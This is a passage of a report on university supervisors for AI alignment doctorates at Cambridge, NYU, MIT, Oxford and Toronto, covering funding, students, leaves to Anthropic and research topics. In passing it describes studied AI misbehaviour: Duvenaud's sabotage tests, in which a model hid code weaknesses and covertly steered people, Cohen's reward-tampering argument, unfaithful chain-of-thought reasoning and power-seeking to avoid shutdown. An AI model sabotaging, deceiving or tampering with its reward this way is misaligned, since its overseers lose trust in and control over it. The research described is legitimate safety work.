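The leave came after Krueger founded Evitable in 2025. The nonprofit campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had already turned towards public advocacy by 2023, when he initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By January 2026, he was describing himself as both a professor and Evitable's founding chief executive (Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*).

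His launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, proposes that governments agree to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and verify that everyone has complied. He compares this with the control of nuclear weapons. He thinks stopping superintelligence should be easier, because nobody has built it yet, and that the remaining barriers are political. He says he does not know whether this plan is the best one, but he has not heard a better one.

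Evitable's fundraising proposal explains why an alignment researcher would put campaigning ahead of research. Krueger thinks most current safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment is hard, or if catastrophe comes another way, such as people gradually losing influence over a society run by AI systems. A summary of his interview with the podcast For Humanity makes a similar point and gives his estimate that less than five years remain to change course. A doctorate that begins now would take up most of that time. Someone who holds this view has a strong reason to spend the year campaigning, and a better-paid university post would do little to change his mind.

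Steinhardt's nonprofit, Transluce, does the same kind of research as his Berkeley group, and a student there could plausibly learn from both. Evitable's planned work would not give a doctoral student a thesis project. For 2026 it planned media appearances, opinion testing and coalitions with other groups, leading up to the American midterm elections in November. The first three jobs it advertised were in operations, communications and running the chief executive's office (*My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring*).

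Krueger initially funded Evitable himself. He sought $1.5 million on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, and had raised $5,182 there by 1 January 2026, a month before the proposal closed (Krueger, in *Evitable*). Private donors had tentatively promised another $40,000. He also hoped for money from the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of which had supported his Cambridge lab or one of its students.

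## New York University: a professor turns to alignment and goes on leave

New York University (NYU) gained an alignment supervisor when a professor already on its faculty changed subject, whereas Berkeley and Cambridge hired theirs. Samuel Bowman had worked at NYU since 2016 on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2022 he started the NYU Alignment Research Group. He went on leave to the AI company Anthropic the same year and has not returned.

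### From language research to alignment

Bowman came to NYU after a Stanford doctorate on neural network models of text. As an assistant professor, he did work that was related to AI safety but not centered on it. In *Samuel Bowman*, a Future of Life Institute profile from that period, he describes his group's work on benchmarks, data collection and human feedback. He was interested in harms that might become more serious as models improved, and he offered to co-advise students who shared that concern but wanted to use other methods.

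Judging by the order of the news items on his older NYU page, Bowman already had tenure when he announced the new group. A tenured professor can take up a new subject without waiting for a university to create a post, and his job does not depend on what colleagues think of the change.

He explained the change in a post on the group's NYU site, addressed to other language researchers. Most of the benchmarks the field considered credible in 2018 or 2019 were already solved, and he thought another decade or so at that pace could bring human-like performance in most language use, reasoning and planning. In his view, systems could cause a catastrophe merely by being competent enough and too opaque for people to check their reasoning. A system pursuing almost any goal hard enough has reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.

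Bowman saw two possible responses. Governments could stop all research that might lead to powerful AI, which would take unprecedented global surveillance, or researchers could find ways to align powerful systems, get every capable developer to use those methods, and help ensure that the systems' operators are governed. He preferred the second and chose alignment research because many of its open problems looked like language-processing problems. He estimated that a couple of hundred people worked on AI safety, with about 0.1 per cent as much money as went into speeding up AI progress.

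The overlap in methods allowed a quick start, and some people at NYU were already working on the subject. In *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*, Ethan Perez, then a final-year NYU doctoral student, offered interns $70 an hour to work on aligning language models from early 2022. Bowman was modest about what founding a group added, calling university labs "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He meant the name to signal that the group's members would choose their research with these risks in mind.

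### People and money

About a dozen researchers joined at the start, including a collaborating professor, research scientists and doctoral students. The group also had an outside adviser and later employed research engineers. One of the engineers had been a runner-up at the World Universities Debating Championship, a useful background for work on debate between AI systems.

Bowman also recruited outside doctoral admissions. In May 2022, before most members of the group he founded had arrived, he advertised jobs in language-model alignment, including one for people who had not yet started a doctorate. A few thoughtful forum posts or research write-ups could be enough to qualify. He asked for fairly independent people because he would be at Anthropic during the first year and could do less hands-on mentoring.

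For 2023 he wanted to hire at least one postdoc or research scientist on a renewable one-year contract paying $90,000 or more. The NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* required four years of research and proven experience mentoring juniors. The person hired would lead or oversee projects with students and staff. A postdoc or research scientist can share the mentoring, as CHAI's postdocs do, but cannot replace the supervisor.

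Like Krueger's lab, the group received money from Open Philanthropy, which granted about $15.7 million to 23 recipients for alignment work with deep learning systems. Bowman was funded to find better ways of using human feedback, and his NYU colleague He He was funded for work on truthful AI. The foundation did not publish the individual amounts. A separate Open Philanthropy grant of $40,000 over three years, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, supported a dataset for alignment research. Bowman also had money from the US National Science Foundation and Google for collecting data.

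NYU advertised access to more than 30 high-end graphics processors "on a good day", plus some cloud computing, but the group shared these with other researchers in data science and machine learning.

Neither money nor applicants seem to have been the main constraint. When someone proposed a New York hub to find talent and handle logistics for the group, Bowman replied in *Sam Bowman* that his lab was "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support for now". He did not say what those things were, but his own time is likely one of them, given his warning to job applicants.

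### Testing debate and other forms of oversight

Much of the group's work concerned scalable oversight. Julian Michael, who was one of the group's research scientists, defines this in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) as the problem of giving an AI system useful feedback on work that the person giving the feedback could not do or check. His example is a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, where a reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether a revision has improved the report.

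In debate, one proposed solution, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who could not have worked out the answer alone judges between them. The idea is that a false claim should be easier to spot when an opponent has a reason to expose it. NYU researchers tested debate with people, and the early results were discouraging. In April 2022 Bowman reported a small negative result from a version in which each side made its case once. The team then added a round of counterarguments, which did not help either, according to *Sam Bowman*, a page of his forum comments.

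He remained broadly optimistic about debate, though not on that task or with so little time and discussion. The experiments ruled out a short form of debate but left open whether longer exchanges would work. He said the group would try other settings and drop those that failed quickly. A doctoral student can get a publishable result from a few months of work on a project like this, even if the result is negative.

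The group's agenda also included "sandwiching" experiments, in which researchers have to solve a task reliably with the help of an unreliable AI tool that has knowledge they lack. This imitates a future in which people depend on systems they cannot fully check. Because the task is artificial, the researchers can find out afterwards whether they got it right. In July 2022 Bowman discussed when such tests might be possible without human participants.

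Another question on the agenda was whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reflects how it reaches an answer. In one experiment that Bowman discussed, researchers shortened or deleted the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. This made less difference for larger models, which suggests that the model had often settled on an answer before writing the reasoning. Bowman pointed out that this does not make the reasoning misleading, since the question may be easy enough for a larger model to answer without it.

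Bowman put more weight on tests that change something in the question and check whether the stated reasoning still accounts for the answer. Using such tests, Turpin and colleagues had already found standard chain-of-thought reasoning unreliable in models close to the best available. Bowman called the overall picture discouraging for anyone who hoped to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. He was working at Anthropic by then, so the NYU group's contribution on this question is hard to separate from the company's.

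Bowman also helped launch the Inverse Scaling Prize with Perez and Ian McKenzie in June 2022. The contest offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks are useful warnings because developers usually expect larger models to be better at everything.

### A sabbatical that became a long-term leave

Bowman's leave was originally a sabbatical at Anthropic for the 2022–23 academic year, according to AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?* His older NYU page lists the leave as running from 2022 "through at least 2025" and elsewhere gives a question mark as the end date. He was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic but still advised research at NYU. He told applicants that he would not recruit students, visitors or staff for 2023–24 or 2024–25 and suggested they write to other members of the alignment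 group.

Bowman now calls it a "long-term leave" and describes himself as "officially" an associate professor. The leave has lasted more than four years, longer than Krueger's time at Cambridge. It disrupted the group's plans almost immediately, since the launch post had forecast another couple of doctoral students in the next round of applications.

Bowman has advertised for one or two doctoral students in a single admissions cycle. If he had admitted students at that rate each autumn from 2023 to 2026, he would have taken roughly four to eight. Some of them might have worked on ordinary language processing, so the loss to alignment could be smaller.

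His existing students kept him as an adviser for some time. The table counts students at the Center for Data Science, one of the NYU units that award doctorates. The counts come from the center's *People* listing for April 2024 and two later versions of its *PhD Students* listing. The last row counts a student advised by two of these professors only once.

| Professor named as adviser | April 2024 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
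|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| He He | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mengye Ren | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Different students in total | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The total barely moved despite a change in who supervises. The numbers are minimums because He He and Ren can also take students through computer science.

Bowman's four students in 2024 were Angelica Chen, Nikita Nangia, Jason Phang and Jacob Pfau. Only Pfau's biography places him in the alignment group. Chen's interests were language understanding and robustness, Nangia's were machine learning and language processing, and Phang's ranged from language to medical imaging and interpretability. Biographies often date from a student's first year, so some of the others may have moved towards alignment later. But students do not always follow a professor who changes subject. The full benefit comes only when he admits new students who chose him for the new subject,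 and Bowman stopped admitting students just as that would have begun.

Pfau is the only one of the four still on the list in 2026. He He, previously his co-adviser, is now his sole adviser. Second supervisors similarly protected some of Krueger's students at Cambridge.

### He He, Mengye Ren and Pavel Izmailov

He He is an assistant professor of computer science and data science. She studies how language models generalise to new situations, how people can verify their output on complex tasks, and how to monitor them for risky or unintended behaviour. She also works on human-AI collaboration, so alignment is a smaller part of her group's work than it was of Bowman's plans in 2022. Of the professors active at NYU, she comes closest to focusing on alignment, and she is still recruiting. Between July and October 2026, the NYU Center for Data Science added one student under her, Haolin Yang, who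 also works with Tal Linzen.

Co-supervision is as common in her group as at CHAI. Of her four data science students, all but Pfau have another adviser. A student shared with a professor in another field may end up writing a thesis in that field.

Mengye Ren, the other active professor, is harder to count as an alignment supervisor. According to NYU Center for Data Science's *Mengye Ren*, he wants to make machine learning more human-like, so that AI systems can keep learning and adapting in natural surroundings. The biography lists computer vision among his fields but contains nothing about alignment. One of his two students, Ying Wang, whom he supervises with Yann LeCun, works on world models (learned simulations of an environment) and on combining text with images and other data, according to Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Ying Wang*. Ren's role in the alignment group makes him safety-adjacent,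 but a student who wanted to work on alignment would need to ask him whether he would supervise it.

Of the six data science students supervised by He He or Ren in October 2026, Pfau is clearly an alignment student and Wang is not. The topics of the other four are less certain, so the two professors have between one and five alignment doctoral students in this programme. The centre lists 58 students altogether.

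NYU gained another possible supervisor in autumn 2025. Pavel Izmailov earned his doctorate there in 2023 under Andrew Gordon Wilson, then joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He returned as an assistant professor at Tandon, NYU's engineering school, and is also a researcher at Anthropic. On his page, *Pavel Izmailov*, he lists alignment as one of four main interests, after reinforcement learning, reasoning and AI for science.

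His best-known alignment work, on weak-to-strong generalisation, would suit a university because it uses current models to study a future problem. People may be unable to judge a superhuman model's answers, but nobody can test this directly yet. The OpenAI team used GPT-2, an old model, in place of the human supervisor, and the much more capable GPT-4 in place of the superhuman model. They tested whether GPT-4 would learn only what its weak supervisor knew or use more of its own ability. NYU Tandon called the results "mixed but promising".

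Unlike Bowman, Izmailov works at NYU while employed by Anthropic, and he taught a machine-learning course in both semesters of his first year. He has recently done alignment research himself. But his company job takes time he could spend with students, and he also has three other research interests, so he is better counted as safety-adjacent until he has students working on alignment.

Other NYU professors work on alignment or related subjects. Wilson includes alignment in a long list of his group's topics, alongside uncertainty and physics-inspired machine learning. Greg Durrett received funding in the same Open Philanthropy round while at Texas, and his group's page is now at NYU (Durrett, in *Greg Durrett*). An assistant professor of psychology studies human moral judgement and AI safety while working part-time at Google DeepMind. An applicant in 2026 may therefore have more people to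 approach at NYU than in 2019, but fewer who focus on alignment than Bowman's 2022 announcement led people to expect.

### Who leads the group

NYU and Bowman describe his present role differently. On 30 July 2026 NYU (2026) announced that the group had joined a Microsoft programme in which universities test AI systems for weaknesses, and that it would receive an unrestricted gift of $25,000. NYU named Bowman, He He and Ren as leaders. Bowman writes that he led the group "during 2022–24". Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, a first-person biography, includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU".

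Bowman's version is more credible than NYU's. His two statements are not independent of each other, but the student lists support them. He had no doctoral students in data science in July 2026, the month of the announcement. NYU may have reused an old description, or may still regard him as a leader because he formally holds his post, but neither would make him available to an applicant.

A reader of the announcement would count three alignment supervisors, but one is away and another mostly researches something else. Similar errors remain on other pages. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* lists only He He as his adviser, but the biography below, which describes his work "as of 2022", still names Bowman as a supervisor. The Future of Life Institute's profile of Bowman still lists him as an assistant professor and includes his offer to co-advise.

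Universities rarely have a reason to remove a well-known name from their websites, and an absent professor has little reason to get old pages corrected, so outdated pages mostly make supervision look more plentiful than it is. Some lists understate it, as NYU's data science list does by leaving out computer science students. The best check is whether a professor has recently admitted a student and is accepting applications for the coming year.

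The announced gift of $25,000 would add little, since it would pay a postdoc for a little over three months at the $90,000 salary NYU offered in 2023.

### Where students and postdocs went

The clearest addition to the supply of supervisors is Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman and He He advised together. Feng left in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. He He's web page lists two more former postdocs who are now assistant professors, Abulhair Saparov at Purdue and Chen Zhao at NYU Shanghai. Zhao already advises two students on the October 2026 data science list. All three can now supervise students, a position few of CHAI's doctoral graduates reached after a postdoc.

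Of He He's three doctoral graduates of 2024, Yanda Chen now works at Anthropic, Richard Pang at Meta and Trieu Trinh at Google DeepMind. The graduates and the postdocs were not necessarily alignment researchers, since He He also supervises other work on language. Of the six, only Feng had Bowman as a co-adviser.

Michael, the research scientist who worked on debate, later ran the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. He has since moved to Meta, where he still works on alignment. Chen, Nangia and Phang, who had Bowman as an adviser in April 2024, were no longer on NYU's list of data science students by July 2026. NYU removes students from that list without recording whether they finished or where they went.

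## MIT: a Berkeley graduate builds a group

Dylan Hadfield-Menell finished his doctorate at Berkeley in the summer of 2021 and joined MIT as an assistant professor the same year. He founded and still runs its Algorithmic Alignment Group. One of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, became an assistant professor at Harvard in 2026, five years after Hadfield-Menell joined MIT.

### From the thesis to the group

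Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished systems that fail to achieve their objective from systems that achieve a bad one. Better computer vision could prevent some of the fatal crashes involving Tesla's autopilot, but it would not fix a recommendation system that promotes addictive or extremist content because its designers told it to maximise engagement. A more capable system would make that problem worse, since it would be better at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and what people wanted.

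The thesis includes a general result about such gaps. If an objective omits something a person cares about, and that thing competes for resources with what the objective includes, a system that keeps optimising will take resources away from it. Under fairly general conditions, the person's losses can grow without limit. As remedies, Hadfield-Menell studied revising the objective as the system works and discouraging the system from changing the world too much. He also had systems treat a designer's stated objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, which they could weigh against the situation the designer had in mind.

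The Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Hadfield-Menell founded, has a broader scope and describes its work as value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Alignment is still its main subject and it takes doctoral students, so he counts as an alignment-focused professor.

### The group year by year

The table combines the group's own list of papers with dates from MIT, Harvard, funders and the students.

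| Year | Papers listed | Papers with Casper as an author | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none | none | Hadfield-Menell joins MIT |
| 2022 | 7 | 4 | Casper, Phillip Christoffersen and Andreas Haupt publish with him |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | Prajna Soni joins in March, Rachel Ma in September |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | Soni leaves in May |
| 2025 | 8 | 6 | Haupt receives his doctorate; Hadfield-Menell becomes an associate professor |
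| 2026 | not available | not available | Casper finishes and joins Harvard |

Hadfield-Menell has supervised at least four doctoral students: Haupt, Casper, Christoffersen and Ma. Christoffersen came from the University of Toronto and works on reinforcement learning, including settings with several AI systems. Ma studies how a system can learn a person's goals from conversation. Hadfield-Menell may have supervised others, since several more people, such as Slocum and Damani, repeatedly appear as authors on the group's papers. Of the four, only Ma has a known starting date in the group, so it is unclear how many students Hadfield-Menell admits each year.

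Casper is an author of 20 of the 31 papers and first author of 13. Many of these papers have authors from other institutions, so the group's output may not fall much without him. But a young group can depend heavily on one productive student, who will leave after about five years.

Hadfield-Menell also supervises students below doctoral level, which leaves him less time for doctoral students. Soni took master's degrees in computer science and technology policy under him, then joined Alinia AI, where she builds evaluation systems for language models. Hernandez's MIT graduate thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, is about defending models against prompts that get round their safety training.

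### What the students learn

Much of the group's work concerns learning from human feedback, the method behind the reward models that Krueger's students tested. In 2023 Casper led a survey of the method's open problems and fundamental limitations, with Hadfield-Menell as the last of its 32 authors. Professors Dragan, Krueger and Sadigh also took part, as did the students Freedman and Carroll from Berkeley, Anwar, Krasheninnikov and Langosco from Cambridge, and Pfau from NYU. These students had few alignment professors in their own departments, and projects like this one let them work with several at once.

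Ma's papers continue the research that Hadfield-Menell began at Berkeley. A system that is uncertain about a person's goal still needs some idea of what the goal might be, but the person may want something the designers never considered. In 2024 Ma and her co-authors worked on inferring goals from open-ended dialogue. A 2025 paper extends the idea to assistance games, the family of models that includes the cooperative game from Berkeley.

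Other students learn to inspect a model's internals. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists a 2022 survey of methods for interpreting neural networks and a paper on finding their flaws with automated "copy/paste" attacks. The second won a best paper award at a machine-learning safety workshop that year. A 2023 paper with Jacob Andreas, another MIT professor, examines why a language model's answers sometimes disagree with its internal representation of what is true.

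Casper's thesis used this knowledge of model internals to test models. In an ordinary safety test, researchers send a model prompts and check its replies. In a tampering test, they also alter the model's internal activity or its weights (the numbers set during training) and look for harmful behaviour that prompts alone did not reveal. Developers can use the same attacks during training to teach the model to behave safely despite interference. Casper is most interested in models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can retrain such a model on harmful data.

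This research also bears on who should be allowed to inspect AI systems. In a 2024 paper, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that auditors cannot do a rigorous job if they can only query a model from outside. A 2025 paper found that tests of language models' cultural values are unreliable.

Several of the group's projects fall outside the training and testing of single models. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied formal contracts between AI agents as a way to resolve social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Haupt studied recommendation systems whose users behave strategically. Other papers cover copyright, deepfakes and the use of evidence in AI policy.

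Hadfield-Menell teaches students outside his group. *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*, from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, credits him with a seminar on AI alignment and a course on AI, decision-making and society. A student with a safety-adjacent supervisor could use the seminar to learn how to judge which projects matter for safety, which Gleave and colleagues thought such students would struggle to learn.

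### Funding and outside work

AI2050's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* lists Hadfield-Menell's 2022 early-career fellowship under alignment. Schmidt Sciences, which also funded Steinhardt, runs the programme. His project is about systems that are uncertain about their rewards, and would let a system change the range of goals it considers possible as its ability to affect the world changes. He also held a named career-development chair for junior faculty, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*.

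According to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), Casper had a Vitalik Buterin Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, so, like Anwar at Cambridge, he depended less on his supervisor's grants.

From 2020 to 2024, Hadfield-Menell was an executive at Preamble AI, which sells AI safety services. As far as is known, he never took leave from MIT for that job. He therefore held both jobs during his first three years at MIT, while he took on Ma and other students and published steadily. His MIT page listed no company post in July 2026, and Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* still described him as running the MIT group in September 2026.

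### Five years from one supervisor to the next

Haupt was the first of Hadfield-Menell's known doctoral students to graduate. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Haupt* dates his degree to February 2025, about three and a half years after Hadfield-Menell received his own. But Haupt's *Curriculum Vitæ* says he began his doctorate in 2019, two years before Hadfield-Menell arrived at MIT. Stanford HAI's *Andreas Alexander Haupt* lists four supervisors, including the economists Alessandro Bonatti and Eric Maskin.

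Casper is a better measure. The organisers of his talk at the University of Maryland introduced him as a final-semester student. By June 2026 he had finished his doctorate, according to an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. That is just under five years after Hadfield-Menell's own graduation, about the same as the interval between Sadigh's graduation and that of her student Bıyık.

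Five years is close to the minimum time for a new supervisor's student to become a supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and Sadigh started groups soon after graduating, without a long postdoc, and each had a student who went on to a faculty post, though Sadigh's student Bıyık was a postdoc first. Haupt is now a postdoc at Stanford and may or may not become a professor. If Casper started admitting doctoral students in 2027 and they took as long as he did, the first would graduate around 2032.

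Casper may not admit doctoral students. Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper* describes him as an assistant professor of public policy and a faculty affiliate of Harvard's engineering school. The Kennedy School mainly trains people for government and public service. Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026) reports that he will teach methods courses and electives on AI governance, and that the school is adding a technology policy concentration to its master's degree. Neither source mentions doctoral students. His engineering affiliation could let him supervise computer scientists, but for now master's students are the most likely to benefit. MATS also lists him as a mentor, but its program doesn't lead to a degree.

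Casper's views complicate the count further. He told Shapira that he supports pausing AI development and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries more about a few companies controlling extremely powerful AI than about AI escaping human control, and aligning AI with a company's goals would not solve the first problem. He pointed to several incidents in 2025, including a chatbot that flattered users excessively and another that praised Hitler. He said researchers had understood the causes by the end of 2023, so better governance would have helped more than new methods.

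Even so, Casper puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent and considers preventing human extinction the top priority. About half of his work is still technical. He hopes the field will make open models ten times more resistant to tampering within a few years, after which he might work only on governance. He would count as alignment-focused if he supervised doctoral students working on catastrophic risk, though they might learn more about regulation than about training models.

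### Applying to the group

Hadfield-Menell asks prospective doctoral students not to email him, because he "can't reliably respond in a fair way". They fill in an interest form instead, which helps him find their official applications. He says he typically cannot meet them outside the admissions process because so many people get in touch.

These rules are good evidence that he receives more enquiries than he can handle, but weaker evidence of how many suitable applicants he turns away, because sending an enquiry takes little effort and some of the people who write probably have only a general interest in machine learning. The form also suggests that he is still recruiting, whereas Bowman and Krueger have told applicants that they are not. Applicants have to make their case mostly in the written application, since they have little chance to discuss a project with him beforehand.

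MIT promoted Hadfield-Menell to associate professor without tenure in July 2025, so he still faces a tenure review. Andreas, who joined the same department in 2019, received tenure in July 2026. On a similar timetable, Hadfield-Menell's decision would come around 2028, when someone applying this winter would be finishing their first year. Professors who are refused tenure normally have to leave, and his students would then face the same choices as Krueger's students did at Cambridge.

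### Other supervisors at MIT

Andreas works on natural language processing. MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* describes his aims as understanding how language learning works and building systems that learn from human guidance, but does not mention alignment. Much of his research translates what neural networks do into explicit descriptions in words or code, which is close to interpretability. He is clearly a safety-adjacent professor, and he has worked with Casper and Hadfield-Menell. He would be a sensible choice for a student who wants to study how language models represent truth or follow instructions, and his tenure adds security.

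Max Tegmark is a physicist who now does AI research, and he is more concerned with catastrophic risk. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was a co-author of the 2024 paper on auditing. In July 2026, on the news programme Democracy Now! ("Less Regulated Than Sandwiches"), he called OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems a "canary in the coal mine". His professorship is in physics, and his public campaigning is not a reliable guide to what his doctoral students work on, so he is better counted as safety-adjacent unless they are working on alignment.

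MIT has also gained Bobu, another researcher trained by Dragan. Her Berkeley thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023), is about getting robots to represent tasks as people do. She has since co-written both of Ma's papers on inferring goals from dialogue. *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) links her with MIT's aeronautics department and the laboratory that houses Hadfield-Menell's group. The article is about household robots that follow explicit instructions and also generalise from them. Like Sadigh and Bıyık, she works mainly on robots that learn from people, so she is also safety-adjacent.

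## Oxford and Toronto: established professors who took alignment students

At Oxford and Toronto, students who wanted to work on alignment mostly went to established professors whose main subject was something else. The Oxford professors kept working on their main subjects while supervising safety topics. Two Toronto professors, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, gradually moved to alignment and catastrophic risk, and both took jobs at Anthropic.

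### Oxford: five offers and little funding

Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning who appears as Michael in older sources, was to supervise Amon Elders, whose doctorate the Long-Term Future Fund backed with $250,000. Elders wanted to study robustness, especially how systems handle data unlike their training data. Gleave thought Osborne was a good match because of Osborne's deep background in Bayesian machine learning, which tracks how uncertain a model should be.

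Elders had five offers, but as a foreign student he was ineligible for most scholarships, so he may not have had a funded place. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Gleave writes that funding was important to securing an offer at all. Krueger's first applicants at Cambridge had the same trouble that year. A willing supervisor in Britain was therefore of little help to a foreign student without funding.

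Gleave often hesitates to fund doctorates. Most people he would want to support can get money from a government, a university or an adviser's grants, so the fund's applicants are disproportionately people other funders have turned down. This counted much less against Elders, who could not apply to most of the usual sources. His case is also weak evidence about other students, since by Gleave's reasoning most strong applicants find funding elsewhere. It is unclear whether Elders finished his doctorate.

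Osborne was already supervising Michael Cohen, a doctoral scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, which could not take students itself. Gleave expected Elders to benefit from being in the same group as Cohen, even though their topics differed.

Cohen studies AI systems that plan over the long term and learn their goals from observations, such as a reward signal. He argues that a sufficiently advanced system of this kind would probably tamper with the source of the signal, because that would get good readings more reliably than doing what people intended. It would then have reason to protect its control of the source and to compete with people for resources. In the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen*, he writes that such tampering would likely lead to the extinction of biological life. The argument depends on several assumptions, and he looks for designs that violate at least one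 of them. He is now a postdoc at Berkeley, according to LawZero's *Michael Cohen*.

### Oxford: Gal, Torr and Abate

Yarin Gal supervised a doctorate on AI forecasting that began in 2019. The student, whom the fund kept anonymous, had a stipend of £15,000 a year (about $21,000). The fund granted $41,869 for the third and fourth years, roughly matching the stipend for that period. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year could add two to eight hours of work a week by paying for things like a cleaning service. Forecasting AI progress helps people judge how urgent alignment is, but this report doesn't count it as alignment research.

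Philip Torr's main field is computer vision. With Christian Schroeder de Witt, he advises Chandler Smith, who studies the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. In Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith*, Smith also lists AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of a model that might be trying to cause harm. Alessandro Abate works on verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. The Future of Life Institute lists both Abate and Osborne among faculty members concerned with existential safety.

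80,000 Hours lists all four professors as supervisors, Abate under machine-learning security and the others under a mixed heading. They are best counted as safety-adjacent. The only safety-related doctoral students who can be confidently tied to them are Cohen, Smith and Gal's student, plus Elders if he took up his place. The true number is probably higher, because the list of students is pieced together from individual profiles and a grant report.

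Other researchers and students at Oxford provide some of the specialist knowledge. Fazl Barez, a research fellow in Torr's group, works on safety, according to ERA. He is also a principal investigator at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Osborne co-directs. Future Impact describes Seb Farquhar as a member of Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team with a research fellowship in Gal's group. Michael Chen, a doctoral student in engineering, works for METR, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Michael Chen*.

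ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne* lists a third role for Osborne, as director of a doctoral training centre for autonomous machines. Such centres train students in funded cohorts, so the role could help some applicants with the problem Elders had, but it also takes time from Osborne's own students.

### Toronto: two professors and Anthropic

Duvenaud became a professor at Toronto in 2016 and became known for neural networks that replace separate layers with one continuous process. He told Filan (2025) that around 2017 he and Grosse decided to try to contribute to AI safety, and each took on doctoral students. Toronto therefore had two professors with safety students before 2019, although neither yet worked mainly on safety. Duvenaud says he was an "AGI-interested mainstream academic" whom the safety community hoped would lend it legitimacy.

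| Professor | Work at Anthropic | Doctoral and other graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| David Duvenaud | June 2023 to October 2024, then back to Toronto | Usually admits about one a year; had not closed applications in November 2023 |
| Roger Grosse | From 2024 or earlier, alongside his professorship | Accepting new graduate students in September 2025, but no postdocs |
| Sheila McIlraith | None known | About ten in 2025, seven of them shared with other professors |
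| Zhijing Jin | None known | At least three doctoral students by early 2026 |

Duvenaud went to Anthropic on an extended sabbatical, where, according to his CV, he led a team of five building tests for the company's safety policy. The tests measured whether a model could secretly sabotage the people relying on it. The researchers first unlocked a model so that it would attempt tasks it normally refuses. In one test, it had to write code that looked helpful but contained a hidden weakness. In another, it had to steer people towards a bad decision without making them suspicious.

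The models mostly used obvious tactics, such as emphasising examples that favoured one side, and people mostly noticed. Duvenaud did not find this conclusive, because someone relying on a summary of tens of thousands of pages would have to trust the model. According to *Safeguarding the future*, from Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, Grosse also had a central part in this work.

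Duvenaud returned to his post at Toronto after sixteen months at Anthropic, whereas Bowman's leave from NYU to work there has lasted more than four years. Duvenaud said a main attraction of Toronto was the freedom to choose subjects that nobody else had much incentive to study, since he had tenure and an established reputation. He also thought Anthropic needed him less for alignment research, which had grown there during his stay.

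His subject changed as a result. He now works mainly on how states and institutions can keep serving people after AI can do most work, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*. He told Filan that even perfectly aligned AI systems might only slow people's loss of influence, because competition would favour those who spent fewer resources on human needs. He has written about this danger with Krueger. He counts as alignment-focused under this report's definition because catastrophic risk is his main subject, but Grosse would be a better supervisor for a student who wanted to train safer models.

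*How to join my research group*, his November 2023 note for University of Toronto applicants, lists deception by AI systems and long-term governance among his interests. He wrote it five months into his time at Anthropic, and he warns students that he will spend little time on his earlier subjects. He tells applicants their chances are probably poor because so many machine-learning professors have left for industry. Nearly everyone he admits has already done closely related research, which he concedes partly defeats the purpose of graduate school.

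It is unclear whether David Duvenaud admitted anyone while he was on leave. His University of Toronto statistics department page still marks him as on leave, but this seems out of date, since his CV, updated in June 2026, shows no full-time job outside the university. The 80,000 Hours list omits him. Applicants who relied on either source would miss a professor who is back at work.

In August 2026, Grosse still described himself as both a Toronto professor and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team. He is trying to trace surprising model behaviour to the training examples responsible for it, so that researchers can investigate the cause. He also works on questions such as how to get reliable information from a model that might be deceiving its developers. He calls alignment the most important thing to work on now.

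As of September 2025, Grosse said on the University of Toronto's *Graduate Students* page that he was taking new graduate students but did not have time to answer individual enquiries before people applied. He also supervises people on short research placements, with one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to MATS's *Roger Grosse*. His doctoral students may get similar attention despite his company job, but nothing confirms this.

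### Toronto: McIlraith and Jin

Sheila McIlraith studies how AI systems make sequences of decisions and, according to CIFAR's *Sheila McIlraith*, has more recently worked on safety and alignment. Her group has about ten graduate students. Two of them, Andrew Wang and Lev McKinney, also work with Grosse, who focuses on alignment. The University of Toronto lists both as former undergraduates in McIlraith's group.

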